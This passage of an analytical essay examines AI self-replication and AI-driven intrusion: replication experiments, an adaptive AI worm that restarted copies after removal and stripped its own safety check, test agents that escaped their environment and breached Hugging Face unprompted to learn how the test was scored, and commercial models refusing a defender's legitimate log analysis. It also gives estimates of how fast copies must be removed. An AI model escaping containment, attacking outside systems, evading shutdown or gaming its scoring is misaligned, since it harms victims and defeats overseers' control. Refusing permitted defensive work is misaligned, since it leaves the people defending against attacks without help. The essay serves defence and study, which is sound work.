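The calculation assumes that every copy is as capable as Opus 4.6, but in the experiment Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. If one Opus agent kept attacking at its own success rate and each copy attacked at Qwen's, there would be about 65 copies after 16 rounds instead of 13,000. Reaching 13,000 would require the weights of a model as good as Opus 4.6 and servers that could run it.

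### What real servers would add

The targets had no firewall in front of the application, no limit on how quickly it accepted requests, and no intrusion detection, as Air and colleagues acknowledge. Rate limits and intrusion detection can catch the many requests an agent sends when it looks for a flaw by trial and error. The experiment also did not measure how often current models can manage the extra steps needed when an application doesn't expose its machine's login details.

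The agents also didn't have to find suitable hardware, because every target had a GPU and enough disk space. The experiment therefore didn't test the search for vulnerable GPU servers, which the researchers think is probably the main bottleneck. The criminals who hijacked Ray clusters found such servers, so people with the right equipment can do it, but their success doesn't show how well a model could do it alone.

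These omissions make the success rates too high as a forecast for real servers. Two other factors make them too low: the study used general-purpose harnesses, and both companies have since released stronger models. There is no good way to combine these effects into one corrected number. The results are better evidence about installation, because the models actually had to move a large file and start a model on unfamiliar hardware. Server owners should no longer assume that an intruder lacks the skill to get a large model running.

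Some protections still work at that point. A server that accepts files only from a short list of approved sources would have blocked the weights, whether they came from the attacking machine or from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. None of the targets had this restriction. In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it, and blocking traffic from the attacking machine would not have stopped those copies.

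### Whether anyone would notice

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reported outside experts' doubts. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, described the work as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks that an agent happened to perform. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who runs innovation at a Swiss business school, called the result "a worm with a planner attached", though he thought the pace of improvement was new. Both descriptions fit the study. If the steps are familiar, standard defences should work against them, including those Palisade left out.

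The experts also argue that moving a large model around a monitored company network would attract attention. Ordinary worms are tiny, while a large model and its software can amount to hundreds of gigabytes. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine in AI work. The agents also varied in how they moved the weights and set up the copy, so a detection system can't rely on one pattern.

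Both sides are partly right, because they have different networks in mind. In an ordinary office, a transfer of 119 gigabytes to a machine that normally handles invoices would look very odd, but that machine probably couldn't run the model. The machines that could run it belong mostly to organisations where such transfers happen every day. Still, an AI company may constantly move large models between its own storage and servers but have no reason to receive one from a stranger's computer in another country. Monitoring where data comes from should therefore help more than monitoring size alone, though the owner has to know which sources are normal.

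The researchers also reply that a copy takes only 30 to 60 minutes, which is too short for most security teams to investigate an alert and act on it by hand. Part of that time is spent transferring 119 gigabytes of files, which takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second. At a tenth of that speed, the transfer would take more than two and a half hours, but most data centres have fast connections.

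The reproduction number indicates roughly how quickly owners would have to respond. If each attempt takes 50 minutes, copies attack constantly, and owners remove every copy after two hours, each copy has time for two full attempts. Even against Palisade's undefended targets, Qwen3.6-27B would then have a reproduction number of 2 × 0.33, or about 0.67, and its population would shrink. A model that could copy itself as reliably as Opus 4.6 installed Qwen would have a reproduction number of 1.6, and its population would keep growing.

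If copies instead last 14 days, the median dwell time for intrusions in 2025, each has time for about 400 attempts and replaces itself if just one succeeds. With removal that slow, the time needed for copying would hardly restrict growth.

### Replication on much weaker hardware

Watkins also argued that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't feasibly copy itself at present because it needs so much hardware. That objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for small ones, which keep improving. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, tried to find out how little hardware a copy needs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), they argue that small models may be months away from spreading across badly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

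*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes splitting Google's open-weight model Gemma4-26B across 15 unbranded Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, so a task of 100,000 tokens would take about three days. The previous section's estimate for a hypothetical chain of 16 hijacked computers was 18 hours, about a quarter as long, but it counted only network delays. The real boxes were slower, but they cost about $825 altogether, and a criminal who hijacked them would pay nothing for them.

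Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. They coped surprisingly well with unusual hardware. One model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of device that Zhou and Freeman tried. Only the larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process. In a test with eight simulated Android devices, GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials.

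These tests made the attack even easier than Palisade's did. The researchers left an access point on the simulated devices without a password, and Saxton notes that they call the results an upper bound for this reason. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) likewise reports that they removed some security steps. So the finding that models could spread from device to device is again mainly about installation. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026.

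The supply of vulnerable devices would limit replication much less than the supply of vulnerable GPU servers does. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, most of them unbranded Android television boxes. Their owners are unlikely to monitor or update them, so the devices would lack most of the protections that companies use.

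However, a network of that size would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100 processors, which a few badly secured GPU servers could provide. In a data centre, 40 H100s could run about 20 copies of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each new copy on household devices would also take a day or more to create, compared with less than an hour in Palisade's tests. This slow growth would give defenders time to react, although they could not shut the whole network down from one place.

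Large transfers would also be easier to spot, because television boxes often download films but don't normally send large files to one another. Internet providers could look for that traffic and quarantine customers' infected devices, even if the customers hadn't noticed a problem.

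## The Toronto experiment: a worm that adapts to each machine

WannaCry used the same method to break into every machine it reached, so Microsoft's fix protected everyone who installed it. Some other worms carried several exploits, but their makers chose all of them before release, and owners could stop such a worm by fixing that short list of flaws. An adaptive worm contains a language model that examines each machine, looks for weaknesses and chooses an approach to match. If the approach fails, the model can try another. After owners fix one vulnerability, the worm can still use any other weakness on the network.

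*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., June 2026) reported an experiment with a worm that adapts to each machine. The team came from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. Their worm relied on common vulnerabilities and needed no sophisticated exploits.

The researchers withheld the name of the model, the code and much of the harness's design, and they consulted Canadian authorities before publishing. They are setting up a process to vet researchers who want access. These precautions make misuse harder, but they also mean outsiders can't yet repeat the experiment or check how much of the worm's success came from the model rather than the software around it.

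### A network of vulnerable machines

The test network, called FakeCorp, consisted of 33 virtual machines. Twenty-five ran Linux, four ran Windows, and four imitated small devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers planted at least one weakness on every machine, taken from CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities and two other standard catalogues.

The planned route to full control involved a published software vulnerability on 15 of the 33 machines. On the rest, it involved only mistakes such as reused passwords, services that required no login, and badly written web applications. Only one machine had the flaw that WannaCry used, so WannaCry could have infected at most that one.

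The researchers ran the experiment 15 times. Each time, they started a single copy of the worm, gave it no map of the network, and left it alone for seven days. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The team did not train the model further.

The harness made up for some of the model's weaknesses. It supplied technical information when the model needed it, and ready-made tools for tasks that small models often get wrong, including installing new copies. Building such a worm still takes technical expertise, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. The experiment is therefore closer to a skilled person releasing a worm than to an AI that starts replicating by itself and has to write its own harness.

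### How far the worm spread

The table shows the averages for the 15 runs.

| Stage | Machines per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified the planted vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a working copy | 20.4 | 62% |

Copies made further copies for about five generations on average, and for seven in two of the runs.

According to the paper, the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the share of machines with a correctly identified vulnerability that the worm went on to control. Fortune's *A new AI-powered computer worm* (2026) repeated the mistake when it reported that the worm had exploited nearly three quarters of the network. A set-up error made one machine impossible to break into in 10 of the runs, but leaving out those cases raises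 the share only to about 71%. The paper's figure for copies, 61.8%, is correct.

Individual attempts failed more often than these averages suggest. Across all runs, the worm made 954 attempts to take over a machine. It identified the right vulnerability in 785, gained control in 346 and started a copy in 306, so 32% of attempts produced a working copy. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, gets about 37% by multiplying the paper's success rates for each stage. Some of those rates give every machine equal weight, which reduces the effect of the many failed attempts on difficult machines.

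The worm spread widely despite these failures because other copies could try again. All 15 attempts on one machine succeeded, but only one of 54 did on another. The worm compromised the six hardest machines in 19 of 90 cases (six machines in each of 15 runs), so they usually lasted the week even though they were vulnerable and nobody was defending them.

When the worm identified the right vulnerability but failed to gain control of the machine, the cause was a mistake in the attack code it had written about two thirds of the time. Guan and colleagues expect such mistakes to become rarer as small models get better at programming.

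### Vulnerabilities newer than the model

Three of the machines had vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The researchers gave the worm access to public information about these vulnerabilities, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). A model can therefore exploit flaws disclosed after its training if it can read about them.

The test was easier than it sounds. For two of the three vulnerabilities, the information included instructions for a working attack, and those two were useful only to an intruder who already had an ordinary user's access to the machine. On the third machine, where the new vulnerability let an outsider in, the worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts.

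Guan and colleagues conclude that such a worm could start using a vulnerability within hours of its publication. The experiment did not measure that delay, because the network had no internet connection and the researchers had prepared the information in advance. But human attackers targeted one of the three vulnerabilities within 10 hours of its disclosure, and an exploit for another was public before most versions of Linux had a fix.

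Owners leave most instances of a vulnerability unpatched for at least a week after CISA lists it, so a worm that reads each day's warnings would have several days to attack the affected machines. It could also try any new vulnerability that applied to the machine it was targeting, including the many that human attackers ignore.

Faster patching would also have left many of FakeCorp's machines open, because software updates don't fix reused passwords or services set up without a login. The 18 machines without a published vulnerability account for 178 of the 337 takeovers in the paper's machine-by-machine table, or about 12 per run. (The overall count is 346.) The researchers chose this mix of weaknesses, so these figures are not an estimate for real companies.

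### Why machines without GPUs mattered

Only five of the 33 machines counted as GPU servers. A copy on any other machine ran just the harness and sent its requests to a model elsewhere. Such a machine can still hold passwords for other machines and serve as a base for attacking them. Because the worm used no commercial AI service, no provider could stop it by cancelling an account.

This weakens the argument that a shortage of vulnerable GPU servers would keep replication small. Palisade's agents had to install a complete model on every target, so each copy needed a GPU server. In the Toronto experiment, 30 GPUs served 15 simultaneous runs, and the two GPUs for each run supported about 20 copies by the end of the week. The invented example in an earlier section assumed 4,700 usable GPU servers. With one GPU each and ten copies per GPU, those servers could support about 47,000 infected machines.

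The shortage of GPUs would still limit how much the copies could do, since twenty copies sharing two GPUs can do no more reasoning in total than those two GPUs allow. The number of infected machines at first grew at a roughly steady rate instead of doubling at regular intervals. The fixed supply of computing power may be one reason, though the small network and the differences between machines probably mattered too.

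The 30 GPUs, which the researchers provided, were also outside the test network. The team did not have enough hardware to put real GPUs into every copy of FakeCorp, so it assumed that the worm had already captured some elsewhere. In the main runs, no copy of the worm had to get the model working on a machine it had taken over.

The researchers tested that step separately. They gave the worm administrator logins for the five GPU servers, this time with real GPUs. The worm got the model running and started a copy of itself that used that model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). Copies that relied on a model running elsewhere worked in 30 of 32 attempts.

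These results allow a rough estimate of whether the worm could have supported itself. In the main runs, it took control of an average of 3.7 machines that stood in for GPU servers:

3.7 × 0.688 ≈ 2.5 servers with a working model

That is slightly more than the two GPUs the worm used per run, so it could probably have kept running on captured hardware once it had spread through FakeCorp. But nobody has demonstrated this in one continuous run, and a worm that started with a single GPU would have spread more slowly at first.

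Many offices have no GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. A worm there would have to send its requests to a model outside the company, and a firewall that blocked unfamiliar outgoing connections could cut off every copy at once. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most of them with enough memory for this model. That figure shows how common the hardware is, but not how much of it is poorly secured.

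The researchers designed the worm so that copies could switch to another GPU server if one disappeared, and they conclude that it has no single point of failure. The main runs did not test this. Every request went back through the chain of copies to the machine where the worm started, so shutting down that machine would presumably have stopped all the copies.

### What the absence of defenders changes

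FakeCorp had no antivirus software, active firewalls or intrusion detection, and every machine could reach every other. The researchers also left out features that would have helped the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later paper on attacks that use AI agents, describes the experiment as stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation.

 

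The results can still indicate how quickly owners would have to remove copies. The worm made about 9.1 attempts a day in each run (954 attempts over 15 runs of seven days). If the number of copies rose steadily from 1 to 21, there were 11 on average, and each made about 0.83 attempts a day. Since 32% of attempts produced a working copy:

new copies per copy per day = 0.83 × 0.32 ≈ 0.27

A copy would have to last about 4 days to replace itself. If it lasted 14 days, the median dwell time in 2025, the reproduction number would be about 3.7, as long as there were enough targets left.

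Suppose that only one machine in ten is vulnerable, and that attempts on the other nine take just as long and always fail. Each copy then produces about 0.027 new copies a day and has to last 38 days to replace itself. If each copy is removed after 14 days, the reproduction number is about 0.37 and the worm dies out. A worm that quickly gave up on well-secured machines, or one with a stronger model, would do better. The estimate is rough, but it shows how much the worm's success depended on every machine in the network being vulnerable.

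Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, is more pessimistic. In The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), he argues that only a perfectly secure system could defend against such a worm, and that perfect security isn't currently feasible. That may be true if the goal is to keep the worm off every machine, but stopping its growth requires much less security, and the defences his own team proposes are all imperfect.

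### The defences the researchers propose

Guan and colleagues did not test any defences, but they plan to release the test network so that others can. They expect even basic segmentation to limit the worm substantially. If the researchers had divided FakeCorp into three sealed groups of 11 machines, a worm that started in one group could have infected at most 11. Real companies need some connections between groups, so the benefit would be smaller. The team also recommends that systems check a user's identity and permissions at every request, so that access to one machine doesn't automatically give access to others.

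An accident during the experiments showed how much the worm's spread depends on credentials. In one run, which the researchers excluded from the main results, they mistakenly packaged the worm with a file of administrator passwords for the whole network. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread much faster. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave.

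Removal can fail in other ways too. In two runs, the worm arranged for a copy to restart after somebody stopped it, without being told to. Several times, it also edited its own code to remove a safety check. The experiment stayed contained because the main barriers were outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't change them. Owners can likewise keep firewalls and monitoring systems separate from the machines they protect.

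The researchers also want companies to use AI to find weaknesses in their own networks before an attacker does, and they suggest adapting the prototype to do this. Finding a weakness helps only if somebody repairs it, so they call for automated checks that a patch works and is safe to install. Removing unneeded programs from each machine would leave fewer weaknesses for a worm to find.

Detection is more likely to work against this worm than against WannaCry, which doubled every 1.2 hours. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. It also left signs that monitoring software could look for, such as unusual connections between machines, new login keys, and the same passwords used on one machine after another. The researchers expect faster hardware and more efficient models to leave less time for detection,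 and warn that a real attacker could design a worm to hide these signs.

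## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Nobody defended the networks in the Palisade and Toronto experiments, but Hugging Face, which runs a public site for sharing AI models and datasets, had security staff, monitoring and a divided network when AI agents broke in during July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can write working exploits. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment through previously unknown flaws in a program that supplied them with software, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

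About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to the agents' records. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model it never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out the same month.

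### The course and extent of the intrusion

On July 10 an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the site and shared them with the other agents. The credentials let the agents do anything an ordinary user could, including upload files. Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets, and flaws in the processing system let the agents read secrets from it and later run their own commands on it.

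From there they collected more credentials and moved into the company's internal clusters. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, took full control of at least one machine, and gained administrator-level access to one cluster. They downloaded four private code repositories, took some private datasets, and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's VPN, cloud accounts and internal messaging system.

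A worker is a compartment on a server, so the 41 workers may have been on far fewer than 41 machines. OpenAI's summary describes the access to the cluster as equivalent to an administrator's, but it may have been narrower, because a more detailed passage describes read-only access to a list of what the cluster contained. In at least one other cluster, the agents could start their own programs.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or user-hosted applications. The company also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. This was the most important finding for people outside the company, because an altered model or software package could have spread the attack to anyone who downloaded it.

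But the absence of an unauthorised package does not prove that the intruders lacked the access to make one, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI's account supports this point. On July 13 the agents modified a private code repository, proposed a change to the code and triggered the repository's automated tests. Nobody accepted the change, so it never reached the software that Hugging Face runs.

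### How long it lasted

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions by the agents, more on the third day than on any other, according to its *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The actions spanned about four and a half days. The first was at 02:28 UTC on July 9, and the last was at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

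At first, the agents worked from an application they had taken over. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, had left it open to the internet without a login. The agents did not breach Modal's own platform. In a passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its own systems. This fits OpenAI's records, which show that the agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face worker at 04:38 UTC on July 11.

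When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity in its research systems. On July 20, staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI made the connection public on July 21.

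For a week after Hugging Face shut the agents out, nobody had worked out where they came from, so the company could not ask anyone to switch them off. In this case, one developer could eventually stop every agent. But if copies were running on many hijacked servers, an owner who removed one would leave the others free to try again.

### The exposed credentials

The 14 exposed credentials were an obvious failure, and Hugging Face could in principle have found them first, since they were on its own site. But cancelling them would probably have slowed the agents rather than stopped them. Anyone can open an account there and upload a dataset, so a person who knew about the flaws would not have needed to steal a credential.

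Opening an account may have been harder for the agents than using stolen credentials, which avoid the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated sign-ups. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation of the traces that the agents left in public, found that the agents tried to build programs to solve these puzzles.

### What the workers were allowed to do

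The flaws in the processing system were in Hugging Face's own service, and the company did not know about them, so installing other companies' patches faster would not have fixed them. Hugging Face could, however, decide in advance how much an intruder would gain by taking over a worker. A machine that opens files from strangers is among the most likely to be attacked, yet these workers held production credentials and could communicate with the systems that manage the clusters.

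Limits on those rights worked in one place. An agent running on GPT-5.6 took over a worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine it ran on. The agent could look up that machine, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests to list others or read stored passwords. But a different credential from a compromised worker let an agent running on the research model read a key to the tool Hugging Face uses to control access to its clusters.

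The restrictions therefore blocked one route but left another open, and the agents could make many failed attempts while looking for it. Most of their actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). A high failure rate gives little protection against an intruder that can make many attempts. Suppose that a company has blocked 99% of the routes an intruder might try, and that each attempt is independent. A person who makes 20 attempts has about an 82% chance of failing every time (0.99²⁰), while agents that make 500 attempts have less than a 1% chance of failing every time (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

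Real attempts are not independent, because one well-placed restriction can defeat hundreds of them at once. Giving the worker no credentials worth stealing would have been such a restriction.

### How segmentation gave way

Hugging Face had divided its systems into separate clusters, but the key from the access tool let the agents see a list of about 54 destinations. OpenAI describes the agents entering only a few of them, but in under 13 hours they went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level or machine-level access in several clusters.

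Some of the code repositories could be reached only through the VPN, which was an additional barrier. The agents found a VPN credential among the secrets stored in a cluster. They used it to connect the Modal customer's hijacked computer to Hugging Face's internal network and copied the code through that connection. Almost 27 hours passed between finding the credential and using it. The barrier may have caused some of that delay, or the agents may have been busy with other things.

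NotPetya spread through patched networks in a similar way, using passwords from machines it had already infected. A network boundary gives little protection if the credential for crossing it is stored on the side the intruder has already reached. Hugging Face's segmentation seems to have slowed the agents by hours, which would have been useful if somebody had been responding at the time.

### A weekend before the response

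Hugging Face probably detected the intrusion on Monday, July 13, the day it cut the agents' access. On Thursday, July 16, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests a date after Saturday, July 11.

A language model helped Hugging Face detect the attack. The company uses it to sort through security records and separate real warnings from the many harmless ones, and several warnings together exposed the intrusion. Afterwards the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. This implies that a serious weekend alert could previously have waited, although the exact delay in this case is not public.

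The next table shows how far an intrusion can progress during such a delay. It measures time from 16:07 UTC on Saturday, when an agent first ran a command on a worker, and combines OpenAI's times with the end of Hugging Face's record.

| Time since the first command | What the agents had done |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | Run code on several workers and collected cloud credentials |
| 4 hours | Found a VPN credential |
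| 8 hours | Gained administrator-level access to one cluster |
| Under 13 hours | Gained high-level access in several clusters |
| 31 hours | Connected an outside computer to the internal network |
| 33 hours | Downloaded private source code |
| 46 hours | Made their last recorded action |

Responding after a full day would have been too late to protect the clusters, but staff could still have saved the source code by cutting access and cancelling the stolen VPN credential. A response within four hours would have prevented nearly everything in the table. Hugging Face was fast by ordinary standards, since the median intrusion in 2025 lasted 14 days before detection, but the agents still had a weekend, which was long enough to do what the table lists.

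OpenAI has published more exact times for a delay between an alert and the response. Its monitoring raised an alert about the company's own research systems at 12:03 UTC on Sunday, July 19. Staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine outside their test environment.

Speed alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's monitoring had also raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the intrusion. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and learned that agents were using a shared program as a message board and as a way into the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert gives staff less discretion. The company estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before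 the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### AI models that refused to help the defenders

Hugging Face also wanted to use AI to analyze the record of the attack, which contained more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work. The analysis required giving the models the attacker's real commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish this from an attempt to carry out an attack.

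Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face finished the analysis in hours and says it would usually have taken days. Running the model in-house also meant that the stolen credentials in the records didn't go to another company.

The refusals hindered the investigation, but there is no sign that they delayed detection. Hugging Face has powerful computers and staff who know how to run a large model, and refusals could do more harm to the many victims that have neither. Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack. It reported the problem to the providers concerned but did not argue that they should drop their safeguards.

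GLM-5.2 is also the model that completed the whole replication process in Anthropic's tests on simulated household devices. The public release of its weights helped the defenders here and would help someone build a worm just as much.

### What Hugging Face repaired

Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the agents' remaining access and rebuilt the machines they had compromised. It replaced the credentials it knew were affected and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on which programs can start in its clusters. It called in outside investigators, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

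Stricter rules for starting programs would make it harder to use a captured cluster for computing power. The July 16 announcement did not include narrower rights for the processing workers or changes to the tool that held the key to the clusters. The workers' broad rights and the tool's access to the key turned one malicious dataset into an intrusion across several clusters. These weaknesses matter at least as much as the original flaws, since the next flaw in dataset processing will probably be a different one.

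Replacing credentials later proved useful. In September, Swarm traces found more than 80,000 pieces of the agents' code and data, including Hugging Face keys, behind public web links. The links had been available for over two months, and Hugging Face had not known about this set of links. The keys no longer worked because Hugging Face had revoked them in July.

At OpenAI, by contrast, earlier agents had left key material in the company's research systems. On July 19, agents running on a different model found it and used it to regain administrator access to one program.

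### What the access would have been worth to a replicating AI

Many of the agents had received test tasks that were impossible to solve, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. They were not looking for somewhere to run. The models stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout, while small programs on Hugging Face's workers carried out their instructions. OpenAI describes no attempt to copy a model's weights. The case is good evidence of how a real company's defences performed against AI agents, but not of how often replication attempts would succeed.

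It also gives little idea of how often agents would attempt such an attack in ordinary use, because the test ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's commercial products. In later trials, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI gave them ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. Such safeguards would not help a company attacked by someone who had deliberately removed them.

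Some of the agents' actions would still be useful for replication. They repeatedly used hijacked workers as a base for further work, and they tried to send requests to other language models through Hugging Face's service for running models. An AI that managed both could keep its harness on a hijacked worker and use a model at the victim's expense until Hugging Face revoked the key.

Running a complete copy would have required a cluster with free GPUs and permission to start a program on them. The 41 workers prepared datasets for display, which rarely requires GPUs, so they were probably unsuitable for a large model. The agents showed that they could start programs in at least one cluster, but they had no reason to find out whether they could get GPUs there.

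Obtaining an open-weight model would have been easy, because Hugging Face distributes such models to the public and a large download from its own site might not have looked unusual. Taking the OpenAI research model would have been much harder, because its weights were still inside OpenAI and the agents had only improvised routes to the outside. One private file they moved through those routes was 731 megabytes, while the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest model Palisade's agents copied, are about 160 times that size.

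The agents might have got computing power more easily by ordering new servers with the stolen cloud credentials, as Thompson did in the Capital One case. OpenAI's report describes no attempt to start GPU servers this way. The agents were also fairly cautious with the cloud accounts. Forlini reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, said they simulated every destructive command instead of running it. The damage they did is therefore a poor measure of what the credentials allowed.

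Any copy in the clusters would not have run for long, since only about 38 hours passed between the first administrator-level access and the last recorded action. That is enough time for 45 attempts at the 50 minutes each assumed earlier for Palisade's agents, so a copy would replace itself if slightly more than 2% of them succeeded. But Palisade's targets each had one easy flaw, and breaking into Hugging Face took far more work.

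The number of agents also helps estimate how much computing power a self-replicating AI would need to gain from such an attack. If 700 copies spent their entire running time attacking one company, they would have to start 700 new copies there just to keep their number constant. In the Toronto experiment, one GPU supported about ten copies, so even with that small model they would need about 70 GPUs. An AI company might have that many to spare, but few other victims would. The estimate is probably too high, because a single agent carried out the main series of break-ins and others repeated steps that had already worked. If ten agents would have been enough for the attack, one GPU could have run their replacements.

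The agents held the computer rented by Modal's customer longer than any other. They first ran code on it on the morning of July 9 and were still using it early on July 13, more than three and a half days later. It required no login, and the agents lost much of their access to Hugging Face before anyone is known to have removed them from this computer. For an AI that could run on modest hardware, a neglected rented server like this would have been a better host than the clusters of a company that was about to notice the intrusion.

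## Frontier models against simulated networks and real companies

The break-in at Hugging Face proves that AI agents can get into a defended company, but one success gives little idea of how often they would succeed. Researchers try to estimate the success rate on simulated networks, where they can repeat an attack and count the failures. In 2026, several developers' models also broke into outside organisations during security tests, which provides some evidence from real networks.

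### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the test covers lateral movement but not the first break-in. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens.

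In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the whole network, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a second network that imitates an industrial site and that no model had completed before.

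The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) joined AISI for a further round in July. The table combines the July results (CAISI, 2026) with the averages from April.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete takeovers in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2, open-weight (July) | 11 | 0 |
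| Kimi K3, open-weight (July) | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models (July) | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

An AI looking for somewhere to run may not need to complete all 32 steps, since one suitable server would be enough. If the best models finished 6 or 7 runs out of 10 and averaged 28.5 steps overall, their failed runs averaged about 20 to 23 steps. The completion rates therefore understate how much of the network an intruder would control.

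A low completion rate is also less reassuring when runs are cheap. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a full run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. If Kimi K3 has an independent one-in-ten chance of a complete takeover on each run, 22 runs give it a 90% chance of at least one, for less than $1,900 even at $85 per run.

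AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best private ones at this kind of work. The gap was wider in a test of writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The most capable models wrote exploits that could run any code for an average of 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 wrote no such exploits. A network whose owner has fixed the known flaws would therefore probably be much harder for Kimi K3 to attack than The Last Ones was.

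The Last Ones has no active defenders or security software, and it does not penalize a model for setting off an alert. Its designers also made sure that a route to full control exists. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI planned to build networks with monitoring and a live response to intrusions, but had announced no results from such a network on its blog by late October.

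The published results may also lag behind the newest models. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5 on its internal cybersecurity tests.

### Getting in from outside

An outside attacker first has to find a way in, which The Last Ones does not test. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured that step. The team, led from Fudan University, built 300 target servers around 30 published flaws. Each server ran one program with a flaw and either one or three up-to-date programs without known flaws. The researchers gave 19 models only each server's address and general security tools, including a public collection of ready-made exploits.

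Success rates ranged from 10.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, released in 2024, to 69.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model had three tries at every server, and one success was enough. Gemini's success rate on a single try was probably between 33% and 69%. It would be about 33% if every try had the same independent chance of success on every server, and close to 69% if the model succeeded on the same servers every time.

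Adding more programs without known flaws to a server barely lowered the models' success rate, which averaged about 39% with one such program and 36% with three. An owner who keeps most of a server's programs up to date but neglects one gets little protection from the updated ones, at least against an intruder that checks every program.

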